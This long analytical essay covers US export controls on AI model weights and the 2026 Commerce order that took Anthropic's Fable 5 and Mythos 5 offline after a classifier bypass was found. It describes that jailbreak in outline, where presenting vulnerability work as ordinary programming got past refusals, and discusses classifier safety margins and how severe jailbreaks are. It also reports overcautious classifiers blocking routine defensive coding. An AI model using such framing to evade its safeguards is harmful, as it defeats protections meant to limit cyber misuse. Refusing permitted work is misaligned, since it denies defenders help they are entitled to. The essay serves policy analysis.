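BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies produced abroad, if they trained the model on chips subject to US export law. A French company that trained a large closed model in France on such chips could have shared the weights with a Japanese company under the exception for partners. It would have needed an American licence to share them with a Brazilian company, and BIS would presumably have refused. The company could have avoided the requirement by publishing the weights.

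### Hosted access stayed open

BIS wrote that people around the world would still be able to use even the most advanced models through apps and APIs, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions". The conditions for approved data centres would prohibit API access only if the government put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

A central aim of the rule was to let foreigners benefit from the models without being able to copy them or strip out their safeguards, which BIS hoped to achieve by keeping the weights in secure places. A hospital in Nairobi could have used an American model through an API, even though no Kenyan company could have obtained the weights without a licence. The June order made access itself depend on a licence, so the same hospital would have lost access to the model.

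### Objections and the announcement of May 2025

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposed the rule when BIS announced it, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports. American allies and AI companies also objected, arguing that the rule could make the industry less competitive and hold back innovation, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. Fatih Oktay, writing in The Diplomat's *Framework for AI Diffusion* series, complained that it would divide the world into AI "haves" and "have nots" based on each country's willingness to side with Washington against Beijing.

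Much of this concerned chips, but Oktay's criticism applies even more strongly to weights. Countries outside the partner group, such as Poland, India and Brazil, each had a quota of chips within which BIS would presume approval, but no quota of weights. Even if BIS approved a Polish company to run a large data centre at home, that approval did not allow the company to store controlled weights there. BIS could answer that weights are much easier to steal than racks of chips, and that Polish customers kept their hosted access. But this left them dependent on access that a provider or its government can withdraw in an evening.

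On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule's main requirements, BIS announced that the Trump administration would rescind the rule and replace it. BIS also told its enforcement officials not to enforce the existing rule in the meantime.

### Whether 4E091 was still in force in June 2026

The press release did not repeal the January 2025 rule. To do that, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to publish a repeal in the Federal Register, and by mid-2026 it had not done so. The rule's entry there records 67 public comments and links to a planned action entitled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". Some lawyers nevertheless treated the announcement as final. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* concluded that 4E091 "has effectively been removed", which is a fair description of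 enforcement.

BIS sent the plan to the White House for review as a final rule on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports. BIS had said it meant to rescind "portions" of the framework, so the weights entry might have survived even if the review had gone ahead. On 17 May 2026, *Part 748*, BIS's online copy of the regulations on licence applications, still invited developers to ask whether their models were exempt from 4E091. In mid-2026, Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) confirmed that BIS had neither formally rescinded the rule nor started enforcing it.

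The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, came to a similar view after Senator Elizabeth Warren asked it to examine the announcement. As the law firm Pillsbury explains, GAO accepted that the rescission was still only a plan and that the 2025 rule remained in the regulations. It also found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can vote them down, but BIS had not sent the instruction.

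When Commerce wrote to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, 4E091 was still in the regulations, but BIS was not enforcing it. Enforcing it would not have caused the shutdown anyway, because 4E091 did not cover hosted access. Commerce had to rely on other powers to reach Anthropic's customers abroad.

### A public rule and a private letter

The 2025 rule gave companies much more warning than Lutnick's June letter. Under the rule, any developer could calculate whether its model was covered, look up which countries were exempt and find out what security it would need. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) explained all this to clients more than three months before the main deadline. The letter gave companies none of this information. The rule also distinguished between foreigners, so a company in London faced different requirements from one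 in Shanghai, whereas the letter covered both.

A public rule protects less against sudden policy changes than this contrast suggests. BIS did not have to consult the public before making the 2025 rule, and it invited comments only after the rule had taken effect. It did not have to allow the four-month grace period either. It then abandoned the rule by press release, after companies had been preparing to comply.

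The rule also took a year of work across several departments, and nobody could have changed its threshold overnight for a newly discovered jailbreak. A letter suits that case better because it is faster and lets officials restrict one dangerous model without restricting every other model of the same size. BIS could keep most of that speed and still give developers fair warning if it published the conditions for sending one.

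## The June 2026 order that took two models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted partners use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws. Glasswing partners had been using an earlier Mythos model since April.

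The safeguards mattered because, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic wanted Fable 5's customers to have the model's other abilities without this one, so it added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks like a dangerous cybersecurity task. It deliberately set them to block many probably harmless requests too, which it called a "safety margin". A user who finds a small gap in the classifiers should then get through only to requests in this margin, not to the dangerous tasks beyond it.

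Before the release, American and British government testers, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours looking for such gaps. According to Anthropic, none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. They did find more limited ones. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5 recorded one of these. Britain's AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. The existence of a jailbreak should therefore not have surprised anyone involved in June, but they disagreed about how much harm this one could do.

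The government knew that the release was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had given notice several times and that officials had not objected. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported Anthropic's stronger claim that it had received explicit approval. Officials who don't object have not necessarily approved a release, so the difference matters in deciding who misjudged the risk.

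### From Amazon's report to the letter

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. In the days after the release, Amazon's researchers found a way to get help from Fable 5 that the classifiers should have blocked, and the company told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the news reached the government. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials suggested that he speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

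The administration may have prompted the warning. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) quotes a person familiar with Amazon's discussions as saying that the administration had asked for Amazon's opinion of the new model.

On Friday morning Bessent met other senior officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. They then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials say the company told them he was at a wellness retreat, which the company calls "absolutely false". A person close to Anthropic says officials first asked for him at about noon and he was on the phone within 75 minutes. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 pm the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details.

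Amodei joined three calls that afternoon with about half a dozen officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. The officials had already shown Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency (NSA) and believed they had proof. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable 5.

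### What the letter required

In the letter, Lutnick told Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text Bloomberg published on 16 June. The requirement covered exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, transfers within a foreign country, and deemed exports to foreigners on American soil. Lutnick made no exception for allied countries or Anthropic's own staff. A Canadian engineer who had worked on Fable 5 in San Francisco could not lawfully use it on Saturday without a licence. The 2025 rule on model weights, by contrast, had exempted permanent staff of American companies.

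Reuters reported that Lutnick had cited a risk of diversion to military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. One of the legal provisions he cited covers that risk, but he did not say what made it likely. This is consistent with Bloomberg's report the same day that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Harvard Law Review adds that he did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models would serve. Anthropic had to work out for itself that the jailbreak was the reason.

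A jailbreak of Fable 5 explains the restriction on that model better than the one on Mythos 5. Nobody needed to get past Fable 5's classifiers to use Mythos 5, whose partners already faced fewer safeguards. Officials may have restricted Mythos 5 because the two were the same model underneath, or because they had been worried for weeks about who had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on *The Washington Post*, report that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that the administration had approved it. Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic says that Anthropic cut off the company's access soon after the government asked. By the White House's account, it first threatened export controls at this point, and the NSA was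 pressing for them even before Fable 5 came out.

Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a further suspicion that a group linked to China had used Mythos. His source was one unnamed person. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, wrote that it was unclear what evidence the government had, and that Anthropic said officials had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. The suspicion would fit the legal provision Lutnick chose, but that fit is weak evidence for it.

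The earlier friction also helps explain what Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July. According to S&P Global, he said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. Jassy's call came one day before the letter, so it almost certainly affected the timing, but officials had considered export controls before he called.

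### Why a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

Anthropic said it shut out its American customers as well because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Checking nationality alone would not have been enough, because Anthropic also needed a licence to supply an American in Paris. The company also sold Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and business customers build such models into their own products, so many of the people who used the model that Friday had no account with Anthropic.

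Anthropic could have asked every user to declare that they were an American citizen or permanent resident and were in the United States. That might have taken only a day or so to set up, but people would have lied, and Anthropic would still have been liable. Checking documents, as banks do, would have been much safer but would have taken weeks with so many users. Anthropic could, however, have readmitted Americans in batches.

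Business customers would have been easier to screen, because an employer can find out which of its staff are foreign persons. After the order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls based on the nationality of their AI users. CNAS lists limiting access to users with verified identities as one measure a government could choose before a full shutdown.

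None of this brought Fable 5 back for Americans before 1 July. One likely reason is that Anthropic expected to settle the dispute quickly. On the first evening it called the order a misunderstanding, and within a week one of its executives told reporters in Seoul that the company was "very confident" the models would return in the coming days. With that expectation, Anthropic would have had little reason to build a system for checking millions of passports. Such a system would also have made a lasting ban on foreigners easier to enforce.

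Anthropic's explanation is weaker for Mythos 5, since the company had chosen the partners itself and knew who they were. It could probably have restored the model to American organisations within days if they agreed to keep foreign staff away from it. That would have been a problem for a bank whose best security engineer was from India, but a smaller one than losing the model. The partners abroad would still have had to wait for a licence.

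Lutnick could also have written a narrower order, either by exempting American organisations together with their foreign employees, as he did two weeks later, or by giving Anthropic a week to separate its foreign users from the rest. But it isn't clear that officials wanted a ban only on foreigners. That afternoon they had asked the company by phone to take the models down altogether. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports that an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. The shutdown gave officials what they had asked for, through a power that formally concerned only exports. There is no record of whether they knew in advance that Anthropic could not separate its users.

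### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's case in a post on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he described the safeguards as a barrier between a consumer product and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He said a bypass that let somebody operate a cyberweapon was serious by definition, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. He also said the company had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

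Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only a few minor flaws. On 30 June it gave a fuller account of the finding. It said that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The company then tried the same tasks on other models. Three less capable models could find the same flaws: its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight models it tested could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

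Anthropic also showed the research report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers tested some code with publicly known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to help when they asked for a security review. It helped when they presented the work as ordinary programming, but they then had to carry out several further steps by hand. Moussouris does not consider this a bypass. She argues that defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, and that a model that couldn't help them would be worse. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, also read the research. TechSpot reports that he found it valid but saw "no unique capabilities" that justified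 such a reaction.

These assessments support Anthropic's account of what the researchers obtained. A foreign intelligence service would have gained nothing from those answers that it couldn't get from a Chinese model. But officials were worried about what else Fable 5 could do. One told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they fell short of Mythos. For that official, the danger lay in the abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards, which the same technique might reach.

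In the comparison tests, weaker models could find every flaw that Fable 5 found in the report, so the exercise was too easy to show whether the technique would also unlock what only Mythos can do. Anthropic says it would not, and that the researchers only got into the safety margin, where the classifiers block routine defensive work as a precaution. The classifiers are designed to make that the usual result, but the design does not prove that it happened here.

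There is very little public evidence from the government that could settle the matter. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler told Congress that CAISI was where the department assessed such risks, so its reported opinion raises doubts about the order. It does not directly contradict the order, because strong safeguards can still have a gap. On the other side, AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* (2026) summarises a *Wired* report that the NSA had found ways past Fable 5's limits on chemistry and biology as well as hacking. If that is right, the agency had found much more than Amazon had. But a second-hand summary of anonymous claims is poor evidence, and this one does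 not describe any test.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal to gain from a finding that the bypass was minor. The company ran the comparison tests, reported CAISI's opinion and chose Moussouris as a reader. Her description is detailed enough for other specialists to dispute, and Anthropic named the models it tested, so people could check at least part of the case. Officials mostly gave reporters their conclusions. On this record, the bypass Amazon demonstrated looks minor, though officials may have had secret evidence of a worse one.

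### Whether Anthropic refused to act

IAPP quotes a senior White House official as saying, "Export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours." Another official spoke of Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic replied in the same article that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call, only a request to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

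The two sides disagree more about how to describe the events than about what happened. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a version of the Politico story, reports that officials recalled Amodei asking for more time and information but not committing to pull the model. Bessent told him that he was making a "bad decision". The claim that the begging lasted "hours" is also consistent with Anthropic's timeline, since more than five hours passed between noon and the letter.

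Sacks said that Amodei had a choice between fixing the flaw and withdrawing the model. That afternoon, Amodei could only withdraw the model or leave it running, because Anthropic had to train a new classifier to stop the technique, which it announced 18 days later. The officials are right that Amodei did not agree to withdraw the model, but this does not mean he refused to fix the flaw.

Officials could fairly say that a pause would have cost Anthropic a few days' sales, while a real cyberweapon in public hands could do irreversible damage. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have prevented the episode. Anthropic also knew more than its complaint about missing details suggests, because Amazon had already told it about the finding. But the company thought it understood the finding and considered it harmless. If it had withdrawn its main new product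 within 90 minutes for an undisclosed reason, it would have had little reason to resist the next such request, and any rival or customer with a minor jailbreak could have prompted one.

Some observers suspected that officials wanted to punish the company for an earlier quarrel with the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection.

### From the shutdown to the return

Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the two sides had reached an impasse, Herrera and Nolan report. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could get past, which many specialists consider impossible with any current model. CNAS explains that a model learns from examples when to refuse, so the boundary it learns is only approximate, and a patient attacker can look for the places where it is wrong. More training can make those places rarer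 and harder to find.

The Commerce Department first eased the order on 26 June, for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress". Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. According to Mayer Brown, Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

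He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the main difficulty was knowing who the users were, because officials could read through a list of organisations but not a list of the general public. Oddly, under the letter's wording, a French engineer at Anthropic could now use Mythos 5 but still needed a licence to use Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards.

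Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The government kept some control over Mythos 5 by agreement. On 30 June, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over when other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, could regain access to the model.

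### What Anthropic changed and promised

Citing Reuters, techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* lists three commitments by Anthropic that the letter of 30 June set out. The company had agreed to look actively for security risks in the models and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments, or if "circumstances change". The second ground is so broad that the models could go offline again even if Anthropic kept all three commitments.

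The company's own announcement was more specific. Anthropic said that some of the following built on work it was already doing with the government:

- It trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and told users that blocked requests would go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead.
- It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside them.
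- It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test its repairs, and send them its reports on attackers before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint research and supply a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard. It also opened a programme through which outside researchers can report jailbreaks of Fable 5, and began creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

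The new classifier stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, by Anthropic's measurement. That figure does not show how well the safeguards would work against other techniques. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but it did not publish how many more. If its account of the bypass is correct, Anthropic made the product less useful to close a gap that had let through only harmless work.

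Moussouris had predicted this before the controls ended. Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the burden falls mainly on organisations that have to protect themselves but will never qualify for Mythos 5. When the classifier blocks them, they have to use a weaker model, while attackers can use foreign or open-weight models that no American official can restrict. Other American developers may also feel pressure to make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid receiving a similar letter.

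Anthropic also proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. CNAS had published a similar set of criteria a few days earlier, which also covers whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or through long tasks that the model carries out by itself.

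On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two criteria, because weaker models could do the same things and the technique unlocked only routine work. It would probably score low on the third as well, because the researchers had to do so much by hand. It would score high on the fourth, because the press has described the technique. An official who believed that the same technique could unlock Mythos's full abilities would score the first two much higher. With a shared scale, the two sides would still have disagreed on 12 June, but they would have known which test to run.

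## Was the order lawful? Whether using a model counts as an export

Even if Amazon had found a serious bypass, Commerce could restrict Fable 5 only under the powers Congress had given it, which concern exports. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein called the order's legal framework "facially plausible". Export control experts told Reuters the same day that developers generally don't export AI models, since customers use them remotely. These views are compatible, because the order covered both the weights and ordinary use of the models, and Commerce has a much stronger claim to control the weights than ordinary use.

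To lawfully stop Anthropic from serving a bank in Frankfurt, Commerce needed a provision that let it demand a licence, by letter, for every foreign person in the world, and the bank's use of the model had to count as an export. The government has difficulty showing that either condition was met.

### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick cited § 744.22 of the EAR, which covers the military intelligence services of China, Russia and a few other countries. The general prohibition in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* applies only to exporters who know that an item is going to a military-intelligence use or user. But BIS can also write to a company and require a licence for "specific exports" if it sees an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to such a use or user. It doesn't have to show that the company knew anything,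 and the item need not be on the control list.

A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. A bank in Frankfurt is not one, but the government could reply that the problem is diversion, because a Chinese officer can open an account from Germany under a false name. This is a fair reading of "diversion" where officials have some reason to suspect a particular route. That reading could have supported requiring a licence for the South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China, if they thought military intelligence might benefit.

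Reading "specific exports" to cover every export to everyone is much harder to justify. That reading would let BIS stop American companies from selling any product abroad, because the GRU might get hold of one. It also doesn't explain why the order covered a Canadian in San Francisco, since a GRU officer willing to lie about his identity could pose as an American just as easily.

The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), looks more suitable because it concerns emerging technologies and is not limited to particular countries. It also allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which can be done by letter. According to an expert quoted by Reuters, Commerce had never used this power before.

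However, the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires a regular process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other departments identify technologies essential to national security. They must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would work. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment. An interim letter can therefore come before a published rule, but on this wording only after the technology has been identified.

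According to Kessler, the letter to Anthropic went through no interagency review, but an earlier decision could still have identified frontier models as a class. The government might also argue that Congress allowed interim controls for technologies that appear faster than officials can identify them. The statute's text weighs against this argument because it treats interim controls as one way to control technology that has already been identified. Unless Commerce can point to an identification, the lack of one is the clearest legal defect in the order.

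Under Section 4817, the Secretary must also consider which countries already face restrictions, who will use the technology and what they will use it for when setting the level of control. Lutnick set the same requirement for the United Kingdom and North Korea.

### What counts as a release

Even if one of the two provisions did authorise the letter, Anthropic would need a licence only for exports and the related transfers that the EAR cover. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* gives two main meanings of "export". The first is sending an item out of the United States in any manner. The second is the deemed export, which happens inside the United States when somebody releases technology or source code to a foreigner there. Object code does not count for this second meaning. A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source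 code, or when somebody passes it on in speech or writing.

If an Indian engineer in Chicago on a work visa asks Fable 5 to repair a program, the request goes to a server, where the model runs and returns an answer. The engineer sees the answer but not the model's weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review concludes that treating this as a release of the model's technology is "a considerable stretch". If the Frankfurt bank sends the same request to a server in Virginia, nobody has released the model to the bank or sent it out of the United States. However, if the provider sent a copy of the weights to a data centre in Germany, that would be an export.

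BIS had considered access ten years earlier. Its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) states that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access by definition does not reveal anything. Some commenters worried that the new wording did not make this explicit enough, but BIS thought its intent was clear. BIS also confirmed that the EAR do not control services as such, apart from two provisions. One covers American help with missiles and with chemical or biological weapons, and the other covers work on items involved in a violation.

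Cloud companies had received similar answers. In 2009 BIS told a company that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. For the same reason, the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. According to DeButts (2014), BIS had issued three such opinions on online services by the end of 2014.

The third, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is the closest precedent for hosted access to a model. A company wanted to let customers use applications on its servers without downloading them. Some of the applications contained encryption software that many foreign governments could not receive without a licence. BIS replied that those governments could use the software on an American server without a licence, because "there is no export of software". If a foreign ministry can use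 controlled encryption software this way, it is hard to see why a bank's use of Fable 5 should count as an export of the model.

These opinions do not bind BIS permanently. Each answers one company on the facts it supplied, and none of the companies was offering a system that could find software flaws by itself. BIS also qualified the 2014 opinion in a way that helps the government, writing that there might still be an export of technology in such a setting even though there was no export of software.

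Under a rule from December 2024, BIS controls "software keys", which allow a customer to use a program, as strictly as the program itself. The government could also argue that an API key is a software key, because it allows a customer to use Fable 5. But the rule refers to the "initial export" of the software together with its key, so it seems to have been written for keys to copies that the customer has received. If a login to a website counted as a software key, almost every online service would be exporting software, and the 2014 opinion would be wrong.

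The exclusion of object code from deemed exports matters most for Anthropic's foreign engineers. BIS classified weights as technology when it wrote entry 4E091, and Harvard Law Review agrees that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. If a court decided that weights are object code instead, foreign engineers could work on them in San Francisco without a licence. In a free speech case the government would want to compare weights to object code, as Rozenshtein did in 2024, but if it made that comparison here, it would lose control over the engineers' access. The government could still stop Anthropic from sending weights abroad, because the first meaning of "export" covers items of every kind.

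### Whether Fable 5 was already published

Anthropic could also have argued that Fable 5 was exempt. Under § 734.7, the EAR do not apply to unclassified software that its owner has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". One recognised way of doing this is to sell subscriptions to anyone who wants one. Harvard Law Review calls the exemption "a plausible out" for Anthropic, which had offered Fable 5 to the general public. The exemption would not have applied to Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

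The argument is weak even for Fable 5. Subscribers received only the model's answers, and they could not pass on weights they had never held. A developer that keeps its weights secret has not published them in any ordinary sense.

However, the exemption exposes a tension in the government's position. Anthropic exported the model to its foreign customers only if selling access amounts to handing over the model. In that case, Anthropic had also been handing it to the public for three days before the order. The government could reply that handing something over does not publish it unless the recipients are also free to pass it on. That reply is sound, but the government would still have to prove that customers received the model.

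### The government's best replies

Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to argue that access to a model amounts to release, since a determined customer can extract much of what makes the model valuable. Commerce could support this by pointing to distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this to its models.

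Object code carries a similar risk, because programmers can sometimes work backwards from it to source code with a lot of effort, but BIS does not treat giving someone object code as a deemed export under the EAR. Distillation also requires far more questions than most customers ask. A translator in Milan who uses the model twenty times a day is not copying it. The argument might support a licence requirement for very large foreign customers, or for accounts that show signs of distillation, but it does not justify cutting off the translator.

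The government can avoid the problem of release by focusing on the model's answers, which the customer certainly receives, whatever they learn about the model itself. Just Security argues that an answer can be controlled technology even though a model wrote it. On this view, the company that runs the model is the exporter, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. The exemption for published information would not always apply. A model can combine scattered public facts into instructions that appear in no single source, and it gives those instructions to one person, not to the public.

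This argument is good for some answers. It fits the qualification in the 2014 opinion, and Rozenshtein thinks it could extend to information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools. But the EAR do not apply to information outside their definition of technology, which excludes most of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a summary of a lease. Lutnick's letter also imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name. He did not mention answers or say which controlled items they might help somebody build.

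Officials could fill part of this gap by arguing that they had to be cautious. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case persuasive. On this view, if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, officials should stop the export first and examine the technical merits later. Rozenshtein likewise says Commerce would have to defend a blanket ban as a preventive measure, by arguing that the safeguards were inadequate.

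The best case for the order combines the last two arguments. Some of Fable 5's answers would be controlled technology. Nobody can identify all of them in advance, and if the safeguards are unreliable, any foreign account might receive one. Section 744.22 refers to risk, so officials need not wait until a foreign army has the information. This could justify blocking foreign users' requests about hacking, and perhaps a ban on all foreign use for a few days while government experts tested the safeguards.

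Caution does not justify an open-ended ban so easily. It can reduce the evidence of harm officials need before they restrict an export, but it cannot make something an export if it isn't one. The longer the ban lasted, the more harmless answers it blocked for the sake of a few that BIS could lawfully control. The government would also have to explain why it wrote only to Anthropic. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that if restrictions of this kind are legal and necessary, other laboratories with similar models should receive them too. Officials answered that no other model compared with Mythos. If true, that would justify the different treatment, but nobody has tested the claim in public.

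BIS also has a narrower power that does not depend on the meaning of "export". Section 744.6 restricts what Americans may do for certain foreign military-intelligence organisations and weapons programmes, and BIS confirmed in its 2009 opinion that this can include providing cloud services. A provider that knowingly sold hosted access to the GRU could therefore break the law without exporting anything. Being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so the provider could not ignore the signs. This power fits the danger Lutnick described much better than a worldwide ban does, although it would not stop a user whom the provider had no reason to suspect.

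### The bill on remote access

Five months before the order, after about 14 minutes of debate, the House of Representatives voted to give Commerce the power it probably lacked. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, with only Republicans voting against it (Chemical Facility Security News, *HR 2683 Passes in House*, 2026).

Supporters of the bill explain their reasons in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Representative Mike Lawler, the sponsor, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items", which he called a major loophole. Most speakers were worried about Chinese companies that rent advanced chips because they aren't allowed to buy them. But speakers often used broader language. One said the bill would let the government restrict China's cloud access to the most advanced American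 AI technologies, and another mentioned tools for offensive hacking.

The bill would add remote access to the activities that ECRA covers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item in another location, if the Secretary of Commerce finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. That would include both the bank in Frankfurt and the Indian engineer in Chicago. The Secretary would have to keep two committees of Congress informed about planned regulations, but would not need their approval. Since this duty concerns regulations, a private letter might not trigger it.

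The vote is evidence that the order went beyond existing law, but it isn't conclusive. One chamber's views in 2026 do not determine what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to clarify the law rather than extend it. Representative Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said only that current laws do not "explicitly" cover remote access, which was a much more guarded statement than Lawler's.

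The Senate has not passed the bill. It went to the Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from Senator David McCormick, introduced in December 2025. PolicySoup's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, still listed it there in August 2026. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the order for Mythos 5, two other House members introduced the Cloud Security Act. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that it would let cloud companies voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. The bill's sponsors still described remote computing as a gap in export controls, two weeks after Commerce had acted as though it could control remote use of a model.

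On 16 November, without waiting for the Senate, BIS issued an interim final rule covering certain activities at foreign data centres that involve remote access to computing power (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Kurland's *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as restricting China's remote access to advanced computing. The rule suggests that BIS believes it already has some authority over remote access, but it offers limited support for the June order. BIS can more easily attach conditions to the use of American chips in a Malaysian data centre, which have left the United States, than to the use of weights that are still on a server in Virginia.

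### Sanctions law and informational materials

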